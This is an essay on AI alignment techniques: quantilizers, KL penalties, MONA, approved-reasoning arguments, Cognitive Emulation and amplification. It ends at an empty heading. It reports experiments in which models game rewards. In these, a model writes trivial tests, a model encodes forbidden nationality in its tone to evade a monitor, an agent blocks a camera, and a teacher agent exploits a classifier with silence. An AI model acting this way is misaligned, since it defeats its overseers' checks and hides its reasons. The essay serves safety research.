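Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect some disappointment, even if the estimates are right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. Its simplest example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth zero. If the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

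Real options differ in value, so a search also finds better ones. Suppose the true values of the manager's possible plans follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Her errors follow the same distribution independently, and her score for a plan is its value plus her error. Because value and error vary equally, each accounts on average for half of any score. The best of ten scores averages about 2.2, so on average the winning plan is worth about 1.1 and she overrates it by the same amount. The best of a million scores averages about 6.9, with value and error each about 3.4. Searching a million plans instead of ten therefore roughly triples both her error and the value of the plan she chooses.

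Smith and Winkler recommend correcting the estimates with Bayes' rule, which they call "disciplined skepticism". In this example, the manager would halve every score. That removes the disappointment but doesn't change her choice, because the plans stay in the same order.

The correction does change the choice when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose a familiar plan scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25, and an unfamiliar one scores 3 with an error variance of 4. Bayes' rule divides each score by one plus its error variance, which gives 1.6 and 0.6, so she should take the familiar plan. But to make this correction she has to know how unreliable her judgement of unfamiliar plans is, and she can't learn that from her experience with familiar ones.

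### When extreme errors are less rare

The gain from search depends on how rare very large errors are. If errors were normally distributed, the manager would practically never overrate a plan by 10. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is heavy-tailed and, when rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, produces an error above 10 about once in 4,800 plans. The table shows averages for the plan with the highest score.

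| Plans compared | True value, normal errors | Overrated by | True value, heavy-tailed errors | Overrated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 7.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.06 | 81 |

The manager couldn't tell from ten plans which kind of error she makes, but if her errors are heavy-tailed, the plan she picks from a million will be hardly better than one drawn at random. No plan is worth anything like 80, so a score of 80 almost always comes from one enormous error, and a plan she misjudges that badly is usually ordinary in other respects. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if errors are independent of true values and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average value of the plans that pass a threshold falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises.

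It is hard to say whether human judgement has heavy-tailed errors. Most people judge most plans sensibly, but a clever fraud can fool them completely, which suggests a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are networks that developers train to predict human ratings. The larger model's scores looked roughly normal on text from a chat model but were harder to classify on random strings. This is mildly reassuring about those two models, but the researchers could sample only a tiny fraction of the possible texts.

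Errors without heavy tails can also undo the gain if they depend on the plan's quality. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, the manager judges very good and very bad plans perfectly, but her errors have a standard deviation of 2 for plans worth between −1 and 1. With enough search, the highest-scoring plans all come from this mediocre group and are worth at most 1. Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence explains why, in an earlier OpenAI study, hard optimisation against small reward models eventually lowered true quality.

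Goodhart's law summarises these problems: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The calculations show that the law doesn't hold equally in every case. With independent normal errors, the manager's score becomes a worse measure of value as she searches more, but it remains a useful target. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that how far the law holds depends critically on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the goal and the measure.

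*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways a measure can fail, including ordinary overestimation and deliberate gaming by someone who knows the measure. A search algorithm can game a measure without intending to, because it will find whatever raises the score, including a sales pitch that exploits the manager's blind spots.

### Quantilizers

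One response is to search less hard. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, proposed a way to do this. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with a stock-trading program that disregards whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a base distribution, such as how likely human planners are to propose each plan. It ranks the plans by score, keeps the best ones that together make up a fraction *q* of the base probability, and picks one of these at random in proportion to their base probabilities. If *q* is 0.01, the manager could collect 10,000 plans from human planners, rank them and draw one from the top 100.

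This procedure makes each plan in the top group 1/*q* times as likely as before and rules out every other plan. No plan therefore becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely. It follows that, for any kind of harm,

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm from the base distribution.

The bound holds even if nobody has defined the harm or could recognise it in a plan. Suppose one human plan in 100,000 would lead to a disaster that reviewers can't foresee. With *q* at 0.01, the risk rises to at most one in 1,000, and it gets that high only if all the disastrous plans score in the top 1 per cent. A program that picks the best of a million human plans will have about ten disastrous ones to choose from, and if those score highest, it will pick one of them.

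The quantilizer gives up some performance in return. With normal errors, drawing from the top 1 per cent yields a plan worth 1.9 on average, compared with 3.4 for the best of a million. With the heavy-tailed errors from the table, it yields 1.2, compared with 0.06 for the best of a million. Limiting the search is therefore reasonable for someone who doesn't know what kind of errors she makes, because she keeps more than half the value if they are normal and gets about 20 times as much if they are heavy-tailed.

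The guarantee gives no protection when the system is meant to find plans that people would almost never produce. If human planners would propose a brilliant plan once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 will choose it at most once in ten million. For the quantilizer to choose it regularly, *q* has to be about one in a billion. The bound on the one-in-100,000 risk of disaster then grows a billionfold, to 10,000, which gives no protection because a probability can't exceed 1. A similar problem affects plans with many steps. If a system draws each of 20 steps from the top 1 per cent, a particular sequence can become 100²⁰ times as likely as it was among humans, even though every step looks fairly ordinary.

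### Penalties for diverging from human behaviour

Developers of language models usually apply a softer limit during reinforcement learning. They start from a base model, which has learned to predict mostly human text, and penalise the trained model for moving away from it. The training maximises

average reward − *β* × *D*,

where *β* sets the strength of the penalty and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute *D*, one takes the logarithm of how much more likely each output is under the trained model than under the base model, and averages it over the trained model's outputs. The unit is the nat. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 diverges from its base distribution by ln 100, or 4.6 nats. As *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) explains, developers use the same objective with rewards from human preferences and with rewards for verifiably correct answers.

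*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the ideal trained model multiplies the base probability of each output by *e* to the power of reward/*β*, then rescales the results to add up to 1. An output that is impossible under the base model therefore stays impossible, but a high enough reward can make an extremely unlikely output common. Suppose *β* is 1 and the base model would produce a certain plan once in a million attempts. If the plan's reward is 10 points above that of ordinary plans, its probability rises to about 2 per cent. At 20 points above, it rises to 99.8 per cent. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 would keep it to at most one in 10,000, however high the plan scored.

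Kwa and colleagues show that heavy-tailed errors make the penalty still weaker. Suppose the base model produces a particular nonsensical text once in a billion attempts, and the reward model mistakenly gives this text 10,000 points. A model that writes the text once in 1,000 attempts, and otherwise behaves like the base model, raises its average reward by 10 points. It diverges from the base model by only about 0.013 nats, and its work is no better. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a model can achieve arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small divergence.

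Training won't necessarily find such a model, because other models can also achieve high rewards. Developers can rule out this failure by capping the reward, but a cap can create other errors. For example, a trading program with a capped reward has no incentive to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

### When the human-like policy is itself a prediction

The penalty keeps a system close to a model of human behaviour, which can differ from the behaviour itself. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this difference matters most when a capable agent is in an unfamiliar situation. A careful predictor can't rule out much about what a person would do there, so it has to give some probability to actions the person would never take, and the agent can exploit that probability.

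Suppose a control-room operator has never switched off a safety alarm and never would. A predictor trained on 1,000 of her shifts might still assign a one-in-1,000 chance to her switching it off after some event she has never faced. An agent that waits for such an event and then switches off the alarm incurs a penalty of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. It incurs this penalty only once, because the predictor then assigns a high probability to more of the same behaviour. The divergence from the real operator would be infinite, because the probability of her switching off the alarm is zero.

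Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives more weight to simpler ones. If something simple and unprecedented happens, some policy can get nearly the highest possible reward with only a small total divergence from the predictor, however safely the humans in the training data behaved. More data reduces the problem very slowly, because simple new events keep occurring. Developers of self-driving cars have a similar problem with road conditions missing from even their enormous datasets.

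The researchers also looked for the effect in a real language model by training an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. They rewarded the agent when a classifier rated the student's replies as positive. The open model Mixtral-8x7B played the student and also served as the base model for the penalty. The agent had a fixed divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

The classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early to establish a pattern in which teacher and student both said nothing, and further silence then used almost none of it. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more empty replies. When another language model compared the transcripts, it rated the untrained teacher above this agent 89 per cent of the time. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent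 did the same thing less completely. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds roughly to behaviour found in one in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even that many real teachers answer their students with repeated silence.

This experiment supports part of the argument by showing that a modest budget allows a lasting change to simple, inhuman behaviour. It doesn't show that the most rewarding behaviour in realistic settings is simple, which the theory also requires. A silent teacher also isn't dangerous. The researchers acknowledge that current systems are too weak to test the full theory.

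One proposed remedy is a more pessimistic predictor, which keeps several plausible models of the operator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models put the chance of switching off the alarm at 1 per cent, 0.1 per cent and zero, the predictor uses zero, and the penalty for switching it off becomes infinite. Because the models differ, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a human for help. If the plausible models include the true one, this penalty is at least as strict as one based on the operator herself. Nobody yet knows a practical way to build such a predictor. It would also limit performance, since it rules out any plan that the operator might never consider.

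### Asking an imitator for superhuman work

A developer might avoid reinforcement learning and instead ask a predictor of human text for a better plan than any human has written. But the predictor's output depends on who would plausibly have written such a text. Suppose 1 per cent of its training documents come from AI systems (all figures here are invented). One in 1,000 of those documents contains a flawless bridge design completed in an afternoon, while only one in ten million human documents does. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an AI system wrote such a design is about 99 per cent. An accurate predictor will therefore continue the text as an AI system would, and the user loses whatever assurance she had from imitating people.

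The same predictor might instead produce the kind of flawed attempt that a human would make, which is safer but not what the user wanted. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) discusses a middle option, in which the model predicts humans who solve the problem without help from AI. The predicted humans have an advantage over real ones because they only need to work out what to do, not carry it out. A user could, for instance, ask for the report that a good engineering team would write after ten years on the problem. This approach extends human work without requiring superhuman authors, but it depends on the predictor treating the report as the work of humans without AI help. That premise becomes less plausible as AI systems write more of the world's technical documents.

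### Approving steps in advance

The limits so far compare whole plans or outputs with human behaviour. In Farquhar, Varma and colleagues' *MONA* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind change what the system learns from instead. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with all the rewards that follow it. An agent can therefore learn an early step whose only purpose is to make a later evaluation easier to cheat, even if nobody understands the connection. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", rewards an action only with

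immediate reward + the overseer's approval of the action.

The overseer, a person or a model standing in for one, estimates how useful each action will be for the rest of the task. Later outcomes never affect the reward for an earlier step, so the agent learns long plans only where the overseer can see why each step is useful. This works even if the overseer doesn't notice cheating.

In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. The tests were rewarded for being correct, but not for covering the whole task. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that a useless program could pass. With MONA, it received the same ratings but earned less measured reward, and its programs did better on separate high-quality tests. The training began from an unusual point, because the researchers had told the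 model at the start that it was a bad programmer who should write wrong solutions, in order to leave room for improvement.

In another experiment, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. The researchers arranged the data so that cash flow indicated the correct decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality always did. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to convey the nationality through its tone. Given the same income and expenses, it praised a Welsh applicant's "very low debt-to-income ratio" but expressed concern about how little money an English applicant had left over. MONA removed this effect, and the model scored about as well as it could without knowing the nationality.

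The monitor may not have caused the model to hide the information. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still encoded nationality in its tone. They suspect that it already tended not to mention nationality openly. The reward for the final decision gave the model an incentive to pass the information to its later self, and MONA removes that incentive.

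MONA also prevented cheating in a simple grid world, where a program earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the game after one block. Given a long enough planning horizon, the program learned to obstruct the camera and push in a second block. With MONA it didn't, and it behaved as intended more consistently when the overseer's forecasts were more accurate. Somewhat longer horizons made up for poor forecasts without leading to cheating, but even longer ones would have allowed it.

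These protections disappear if approval depends on actual outcomes. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers based their approval of each summary on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made from it, and the model again learned to encode nationality. An overseer who consults a prediction market could make a similar mistake, because traders might notice the hidden signal, correctly predict a high reward and raise the price. The overseer would then unknowingly approve the cheating.

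Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA rules out good plans that nobody understands along with bad ones. In the second game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, move 37 looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A human overseer would probably not have approved it, so a program trained with MONA would probably not have learned to play it. The method can still exceed human performance, because people can often recognise a good step that they wouldn't have thought of. The researchers did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, when developers could usually detect and correct cheating.

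MONA also doesn't prevent a single step from winning approval by fooling the overseer, as when a chatbot flatters a user or a program prints the answers that the tests expect. The overseer's approval is an estimate, and training searches for the steps that score highest on it. Shorter steps are easier to judge, which should make very large errors rarer, but a highly capable system might do serious damage in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues expect that a safe step size for such a system could be hard to find. Their experiments can't settle this because the language-model tasks had only two steps.

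## The argument that human-approved reasoning steps make a system safe

With MONA, an overseer approves what a system does at each step. People could instead approve the way the system thinks. Daniel Dewey argued for this in 2017, when he led work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of such research. He was explaining why he doubted MIRI's formal approach, and he drew heavily on the writing of the safety researcher Paul Christiano.

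Dewey observed that AI systems usually pick up their methods of deciding as a by-product of learning something else, such as which actions earn a reward. He suggested training the reasoning itself, so that it matches human demonstrations or wins human approval. His argument needs three premises:

1. Training can make a system reason in steps that a person would accept on inspection, and developers can become confident that it does.
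2. A very harmful decision would need at least one step that people reject.
3. Reasoning of this kind is enough for strong performance.

The first two premises make the system safe. Without the third, developers who want the most capable system will build something else. Dewey said the least about the third premise. He mainly argued that the approach fits current methods and is broad enough to apply to early advanced systems. He called his arguments loose and noted that researchers had done little work on the subject.

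The argument is appealing partly because human reasoning contains more than logic. A hospital manager who calculates that she could save money by selling the emergency stock of medicine will still ask what would happen in an epidemic. People use such sanity checks, along with rules of thumb and value judgements, when they don't know which theory of good reasoning is correct. A system trained on approved reasoning could learn these habits without anyone writing that theory down.

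### Caution and a rough grasp of what people want

Dewey also wanted the system to consult people more and act more conservatively when a case is unfamiliar, when it doubts that people would approve of its reasoning, when it can't predict the consequences well, and when an action could do significant harm. For example, a system that runs a city's water supply might adjust the pumps by itself but call an engineer before trying a new chemical.

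Letting a system act alone when it expects approval is safe only if it can accurately estimate how likely approval is. Suppose it acts alone whenever it estimates at least a 95 per cent chance that its supervisors would approve. If its estimates are accurate, they will object to no more than one in 20 of these actions. If they would actually approve of only 70 per cent, they will object to six in 20. The model that Sarfati and colleagues studied made errors of about that size in its most confident forecasts.

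Requiring a system to imitate human judgement perfectly would be hopeless, and Christiano argued that it isn't necessary. Even a vague understanding of people is enough to guess that they wouldn't approve of an AI system killing its user. He compared the right interpretation of human preferences to the centre of a massive crater and wrote that "we just need to land in the crater." A system that starts anywhere inside it will ask its user what to do and avoid manipulating her, and her answers will gradually correct its remaining mistakes.

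The corrections help only if the system doesn't distort them. Suppose each round of feedback removes half of the system's error about what its user wants, but the system's misleading reports add back a share *k* of the error at the start of the round. Each round then multiplies the error by 0.5 + *k*. If *k* is 0.1, ten rounds reduce the error to 0.6 per cent of its original size. If *k* is 0.6, they make it 2.6 times as large. A system that understands people less well will probably mislead them more, so *k* should grow with the initial error, and at some point feedback stops helping.

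Christiano's example also involves an obvious harm. A rough grasp of preferences is enough to reject killing the user, but may not be enough to choose between two pension reforms that experts disagree about. A system that searches widely for plans people would like will also tend to find the ones where its understanding of their preferences is wrong, as happened with the manager's highest-rated plans. Christiano's claim is therefore more convincing for a system that asks people often and searches little.

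### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

Today's language models seem to satisfy the first premise, because they write out their reasoning in ordinary language. But approving that reasoning protects people only if they can understand it and the reasoning produces the decision.

Imitating human writing may not satisfy the first of these conditions. A grandmaster may see the right move at once and later write three lines of analysis to justify it. A model that imitates her notes learns how she justifies moves, which may differ from how she finds them.

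Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by removing or changing that reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. In tests of some outcome-trained models, the answers often stayed the same on puzzles and forecasting tasks.

A model that gives the same answer when its written reasoning is altered may still have used that reasoning, since it might reach the answer in two ways, as a person might do a sum both in her head and on paper. But the unwritten way matters for safety because nobody has inspected it. Models probably depend more on written steps when a problem is too long to solve without them. DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote longer responses as its mathematics scores rose, which suggests that at least some of the extra text was useful.

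Training on outcomes also does not reward a model for keeping its reasoning readable. DeepSeek-AI's fix for reasoning that mixed languages reduced performance only slightly, but a developer in close competition might not accept a larger reduction.

Reasoning can mislead even when it is readable and produces the decision. In Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment, a loan officer could have followed every sentence of the summaries, but their tone revealed the applicant's nationality. An officer who approved such a summary as a fair account of income and expenses would have missed a forbidden reason for the decision.

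None of these models was trained as Dewey proposed, so their failures don't refute his first premise. They show what can happen when developers reward outcomes and hope that the written reasoning stays honest. Training on worked examples before rewarding outcomes and rewarding steps as MONA does both reduced such failures, which is encouraging.

Rewarding approved steps directly can still lead to reward hacking. The first premise is therefore plausible for a system that developers design to satisfy it, but it poorly describes models trained mainly on outcomes.

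### Acceptable steps, unacceptable plan

Even if a system really does reason in approved steps, the steps may combine badly. Suppose a ministry asks an AI system how to save money on an island that has an old bridge, a new bridge, a ferry and a small hospital. The system reasons as follows:

1. The new bridge can carry all the traffic, so the ministry can demolish the old one.
2. Hardly anyone takes the ferry any more, so the ministry can cancel it.
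3. A larger hospital on the mainland is 20 minutes away by road, so the ministry can close the one on the island.
4. The new bridge needs two weeks of repairs, which cost least in January, so the ministry should close it then.

A reviewer who considers each step separately could accept all four, even though together they leave the islanders with no way to reach a hospital for two weeks in January. She would also miss the danger if she compared the steps in pairs or threes, because it arises only when all four are taken. To find it, she would have to check the steps in sets of four, and a 40-step plan contains 91,390 such sets.

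One reply is that people should judge the finished plan as well as its steps. A reviewer who asks how a sick islander would get to hospital in January will reject this plan. Dewey could add that a good human planner would ask that question herself, so people wouldn't endorse reasoning that leaves it out. This is a fair answer for a plan with four steps, but it requires people to approve a whole method of planning and decide whether its checks are sufficient. If the plan has 10,000 steps in a field the reviewer barely knows, she may not think of the question that would expose the danger.

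In another defence, Dewey argued that a system that reasons as people do won't look for strange exceptions where its rules fail, unless human reasoning supports doing so. Nobody in the example was trying to isolate the island, so a system that imitated human planners would make this mistake about as often as they do.

But people do endorse searching for the cheapest plan, and this step can turn a rare human mistake into a regular one. Suppose human planners adopt each of the four measures in one plan out of ten, independently of the others. They then make the mistake of adopting all four together in one plan out of 10,000. A system that compares all 16 combinations and picks the cheapest will adopt all four every time, because each saves money.

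Dewey's advice on caution would help here, since closing a hospital is the kind of action a system should consult people about. But if it asks only whether the islanders could use the mainland hospital, people will say yes, because the new bridge is open. To ask the right question, the system has to notice how the closures interact, and a system that noticed this would probably have rejected the plan anyway.

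Mistakes in approval also accumulate in long plans. If one approved step in 200 is unsound, a plan with 200 steps has about a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one unsound step. Most of these errors would be harmless, but a standard of review that suits a short argument may be too lax for a long one.

The second premise therefore holds better for deliberate harm than for accidents. A plan to cut off the island on purpose would need an explicit step to do so, or a deception that reviewers might catch, while an accident needs neither. Approving the steps reduces the risk of disaster but doesn't eliminate it.

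It remains an open question whether approved reasoning can also perform well enough. People would probably reject some excellent steps, such as AlphaGo's move 37. One of Dewey's own reasons for doubt was that a system far more capable than people might be much harder to align if it used learned rules of reasoning instead of formally specified ones. Christiano hoped to reach high performance through amplification, which divides a question among many human-like reasoners.

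### Cognitive Emulation

Conjecture chose not to rely on the third premise. Its Cognitive Emulation proposal of February 2023 was to build systems that reason as people do and to limit them to roughly human ability. The company wanted to copy the logic of human thought rather than the workings of the brain. A part of the system could be a neural network or ordinary code, as long as it produced what a human thinker would at that point and did nothing unexpected in the background.

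Conjecture uses "Magic" to mean any computation that works although nobody understands how. The term covers most of machine learning and much of human intuition. Since a useful system will need some Magic, engineers should use as little as possible and record where they use it. Conjecture compares this with the programming language Rust, which prevents certain memory errors by default and requires programmers to mark any code that gives up this protection.

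For example, a chess program of this type might use a small neural network in place of a grandmaster's intuition. The network suggests three moves, and ordinary code works through the likely replies to each, picks one, and records the reasons for the choice. Nobody knows exactly how the network chooses its suggestions, but the engineers know that it only suggests moves.

Such a program would lose games in familiar ways, perhaps by overlooking a quiet move that its intuition didn't suggest. Conjecture expects its systems to fail in human-like ways when they are unsure. Such failures are easier to prepare for than failures like KataGo's.

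In July 2023, Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* said the company's engineers would avoid ever larger general models, autonomous agents, big opaque systems, and training a whole system by optimising its final results. If engineers instead train the parts separately, without using the final result to adjust them all, they remove the incentive for one part to pass hidden information to another.

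This design supports Dewey's first premise better than reading a finished model's reasoning does, because each part can pass on its result in a form that people can inspect. It is hard to judge how much Magic the parts would still need, because Conjecture withheld most technical details in 2023. It did so because other companies were racing to build the most powerful systems they could.

Conjecture acknowledges that its systems would be less powerful than superintelligence and writes that "this is the point", since it knows of no safe way to build opaque autonomous systems at that level. It proposes a test for any emulation, which is that it should be able to replace a person in an existing arrangement without changing much about how the arrangement works. A superhuman system would fail this test.

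Cognitive Emulation avoids the question of whether human methods stay safe beyond human ability. Connor Leahy, who ran Conjecture, said in a 2023 interview that such a system could probably be made superhuman easily, by "changing variables", and that the case for its safety would then no longer hold. Conjecture hoped to use emulations to speed up research on aligning more powerful systems, so someone would still have to answer the question later.

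Keeping a system within human limits may also be harder than understanding it. Three readers of the proposal pointed out that a complete understanding of a two-year-old's brain would show what the child can do now, but not what she will be able to do at 30. A system that learns as it works raises the same problem. A million copies of a system with ordinary human ability could also do things together that no person or company has done.

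### Human institutions and rival developers

Conjecture based much of its case on people's long experience of building laws, companies and professions that keep human-level reasoners reasonably safe and useful. It argued that a system with human abilities could fit into these institutions. The computer engineer Wei Dai replied that people don't know how to build such institutions. He argued that they haven't learned to create a corporation or an economy whose most powerful leaders behave responsibly, and that even organisations devoted to AI safety race to increase capabilities and hand them to others with few controls. As evidence, he quoted Conjecture's statement that it was keeping details secret because of the race.

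Dai's objection also weakens Dewey's second premise. Each company in a race can reason that its rivals won't stop, that it is more careful than they are, and that it should therefore stay ahead. Many people would accept each step, yet the result may be a race they all consider dangerous.

Conjecture can reply that its system only has to be safer than the alternative. Human failures are familiar and usually limited, while those of an opaque superhuman system might be neither. This is a reasonable defence of a single emulation, but human failures are limited partly because people work slowly, get tired and need others to cooperate. Software that runs quickly in many copies lacks those restraints, even if it thinks exactly as a person does.

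Another objection is that competitors won't accept the limit. Conjecture conceded that its approach was slower and compared it to Deep Blue, a chess computer that needed a great deal of specialised human work and was far weaker than the simpler AlphaZero. A company that builds the equivalent of Deep Blue can expect to lose customers to one that builds the equivalent of AlphaZero. If an emulation succeeded, a rival could copy the design and remove the limit.

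In 2023, Leahy proposed offering everyone the economic benefits of emulations in exchange for a promise not to build more powerful AI. He later called the choice between understandable and opaque systems a political matter. One critic replied that governments would struggle to enforce such a vague boundary when companies could gain so much by crossing it. Without enforcement, even a safe emulation would not protect people from the failures of a competitor's system.

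In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (December 2024), Leahy and Alfour presented the programme mainly as software engineering. "Cognitive software" would carry out any task that a person could write on a sheet of paper and hand to an intern. They retell a former Oracle employee's account of the company's database, whose code is so tangled that engineers run millions of tests after changing one line. Those engineers can at least test each small part separately, which Leahy and Alfour say nobody can do with a neural network.

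By then the emulation of human thinking had become a late stage of the plan. Leahy said he was most confident in the earlier stages, which were to combine language models with ordinary code and develop good engineering practice. He also said that Conjecture couldn't afford the computing power or staff to begin research on training its own models from scratch, so it worked on adjusting existing ones.

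Leahy announced in March 2026 that the Conjecture project was ending. He became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent superintelligent AI from causing human extinction. The project's end is only weak evidence against Cognitive Emulation as a design, because Conjecture lacked the resources for much of the research. The shortage of money fits the objection about competitors, since a slower method is harder to fund while other companies sell more capable systems.

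## Extending human reasoning by dividing and repeating it

Conjecture accepted roughly human ability in exchange for human-like reasoning. Paul Christiano hoped to avoid that trade-off. Engineers at an aircraft manufacturer, each doing work that one person can do, together design airliners that none of them could design alone. Christiano wanted to organise copies of an AI system in a similar way, then train a single system to match what the whole group produces. If this works, reasoning in steps people approve can also perform well, which is the premise Dewey's argument lacked.

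### Amplification

Researchers call this approach amplification. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe it as a repeating cycle:

1. A person receives a question and splits it into smaller ones.
2. Copies of an AI assistant answer the smaller questions, and the person combines their answers.
3. Training teaches the assistant to give the combined answer directly.
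4. The person starts again with the improved assistant, so the same effort now answers harder questions.

At first the assistant answers at random, so the person has to work alone. The assistant learns to copy her simplest answers, and she can then use those answers to build slightly better ones. To save her time, a second model learns to predict how she splits questions and combines answers, and it generates most of the training data. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) adds a safeguard in which the person and the current assistant together inspect the model being trained whenever the target it imitates changes.

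AlphaGo Zero learned in a similar way. It used search to improve on its network's moves, then trained the network to match the search. Unlike Go, amplification has no winner or other outside measure of a good answer, so the standard comes entirely from how the person splits the questions and combines the answers.

Christiano and colleagues tested the cycle on five toy problems. In one, each of 64 items points to another, and the assistant has to say where a chain of up to 63 pointers ends. To follow 40 pointers, it can ask where the first 20 lead and then where 20 more lead from there. The assistant learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, and it needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of splitting instead of tens of millions of correct answers. However, a short program, not a person, demonstrated the splitting, so the tests can't show whether people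 can split real problems.

Christiano and colleagues expect that the finished assistant will generally not divide a problem the way the person does. They see this as an advantage, because treating a problem as a whole can be much more efficient. But it also weakens the link with Dewey's argument, since people may have approved every step that produced the training answers without approving the procedure the assistant now uses.

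### A tree of people

Christiano describes the ideal limit of this process in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). A person can put any question to a machine that answers exactly as she would if she had such a machine, so she consults copies of herself, who consult further copies. Christiano considered this the best available precise definition of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he said it had plenty of problems.

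Christiano and colleagues give the choice between two transit designs for a city as an example of a suitable question. Nobody can train a system on the results, because each takes about ten years to arrive. Suppose the first design is a 12-kilometre surface tram line, and the second is a 9-kilometre line with 3 kilometres in a tunnel (the figures are invented). The person at the top asks three copies of herself which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong.

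The copy asked about cost asks other copies about construction and maintenance. The copy asked about construction requests the prices of comparable projects and learns that surface lines cost about £50 million a kilometre and tunnels £150 million. She reports £600 million for the first design and £750 million for the second. Maintenance adds £30 million to the difference, so the person at the top learns that the second design costs £180 million more. Another copy tells her that the second design would carry 10,000 more passengers a day. She decides for herself whether the extra passengers are worth the money, since that is a value judgement.

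If each person asks three questions and the tree continues for ten levels below the top, it contains 88,573 people. If each works for an hour, together they do about as much work as one person does in 49 years. Nobody would build such a tree, but a trained assistant might approximate its answer.

One reader pointed out that the definition may allow many trees, some of them strange. For example, if everyone in an endless tree passes the question on and repeats whatever answer comes back, any answer fits the definition. The training cycle should avoid this, because it begins with a person who has no useful help and must answer for herself.

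### How errors add up

Suppose a conclusion depends on a chain of 1,000 steps, and a person gets each step right 99 per cent of the time. The chance that the whole chain is free of errors is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000.

If three people work on each step and the majority decides, a step fails only when at least two of them are wrong. With independent errors, the chance of that is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298.

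The chance of an error-free chain rises to about 74 per cent. But people share misconceptions. Suppose that on 0.2 per cent of steps everyone makes the same mistake, and on the rest each person errs independently 0.8 per cent of the time. Each person is still right on about 99 per cent of steps.

| Who decides each step | Chance of 1,000 steps without an error |
|---|---|
| One person | 0.004% |
| Three people, independent errors | 74% |
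| Five people, independent errors | 99% |
| Three people, a fifth of errors shared | 11% |
| Any number of people, a fifth of errors shared | at most 14% |

Voting also makes errors more likely on steps that most people get wrong, just as copying the most popular chess move does when most players make the same mistake.

The technical note *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks* cites MAKER, a system that used votes among language-model samples to complete a million steps without an error. MAKER could verify its steps by definite rules, but there are no such rules for comparing tram designs. The note identifies shared errors as the main constraint when language models check each other's work. Shared errors are a particular problem for amplification, which consults copies of one assistant, because several attempts by the same model will differ in their careless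 mistakes but tend to repeat its misconceptions.

A tree of subquestions can tolerate errors better than a chain of steps, because the person combining the answers can compare them. Someone who receives three cost estimates, for example, will probably question one that is ten times the others. But amplification also repeats the process, and each round can build on the errors of the last. In the toy problems, the assistant was always somewhat less accurate than the team of person and assistant it learned from, and accuracy fell slightly with each further level of division.

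Christiano proposed adding a vote to every round. Suppose each answer relies on ten helpers, and a single bad helper spoils it. If each helper is bad with a small probability *ε*, the answer is bad with a probability of about 10*ε*, and a majority of three such answers is bad with a probability of about 3 × (10*ε*)², or 300*ε*². The round therefore lowers the failure rate only if *ε* is below one in 300. A starting rate of 0.1 per cent falls to 0.03 per cent after one round, but a starting rate of 1 per cent rises to 2.6 per cent after one round and about 13 per cent after two.

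Christiano acknowledged that voting is harder to use on open-ended work. Three good planners may propose three different tram routes, so each must be able to recognise a good proposal that isn't their own. A plan with many stages is harder still, because the others must be able to continue it if its author fails. The voters also need similar abilities, since one very capable and malicious member could sway the rest.

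### Can all thinking be divided?

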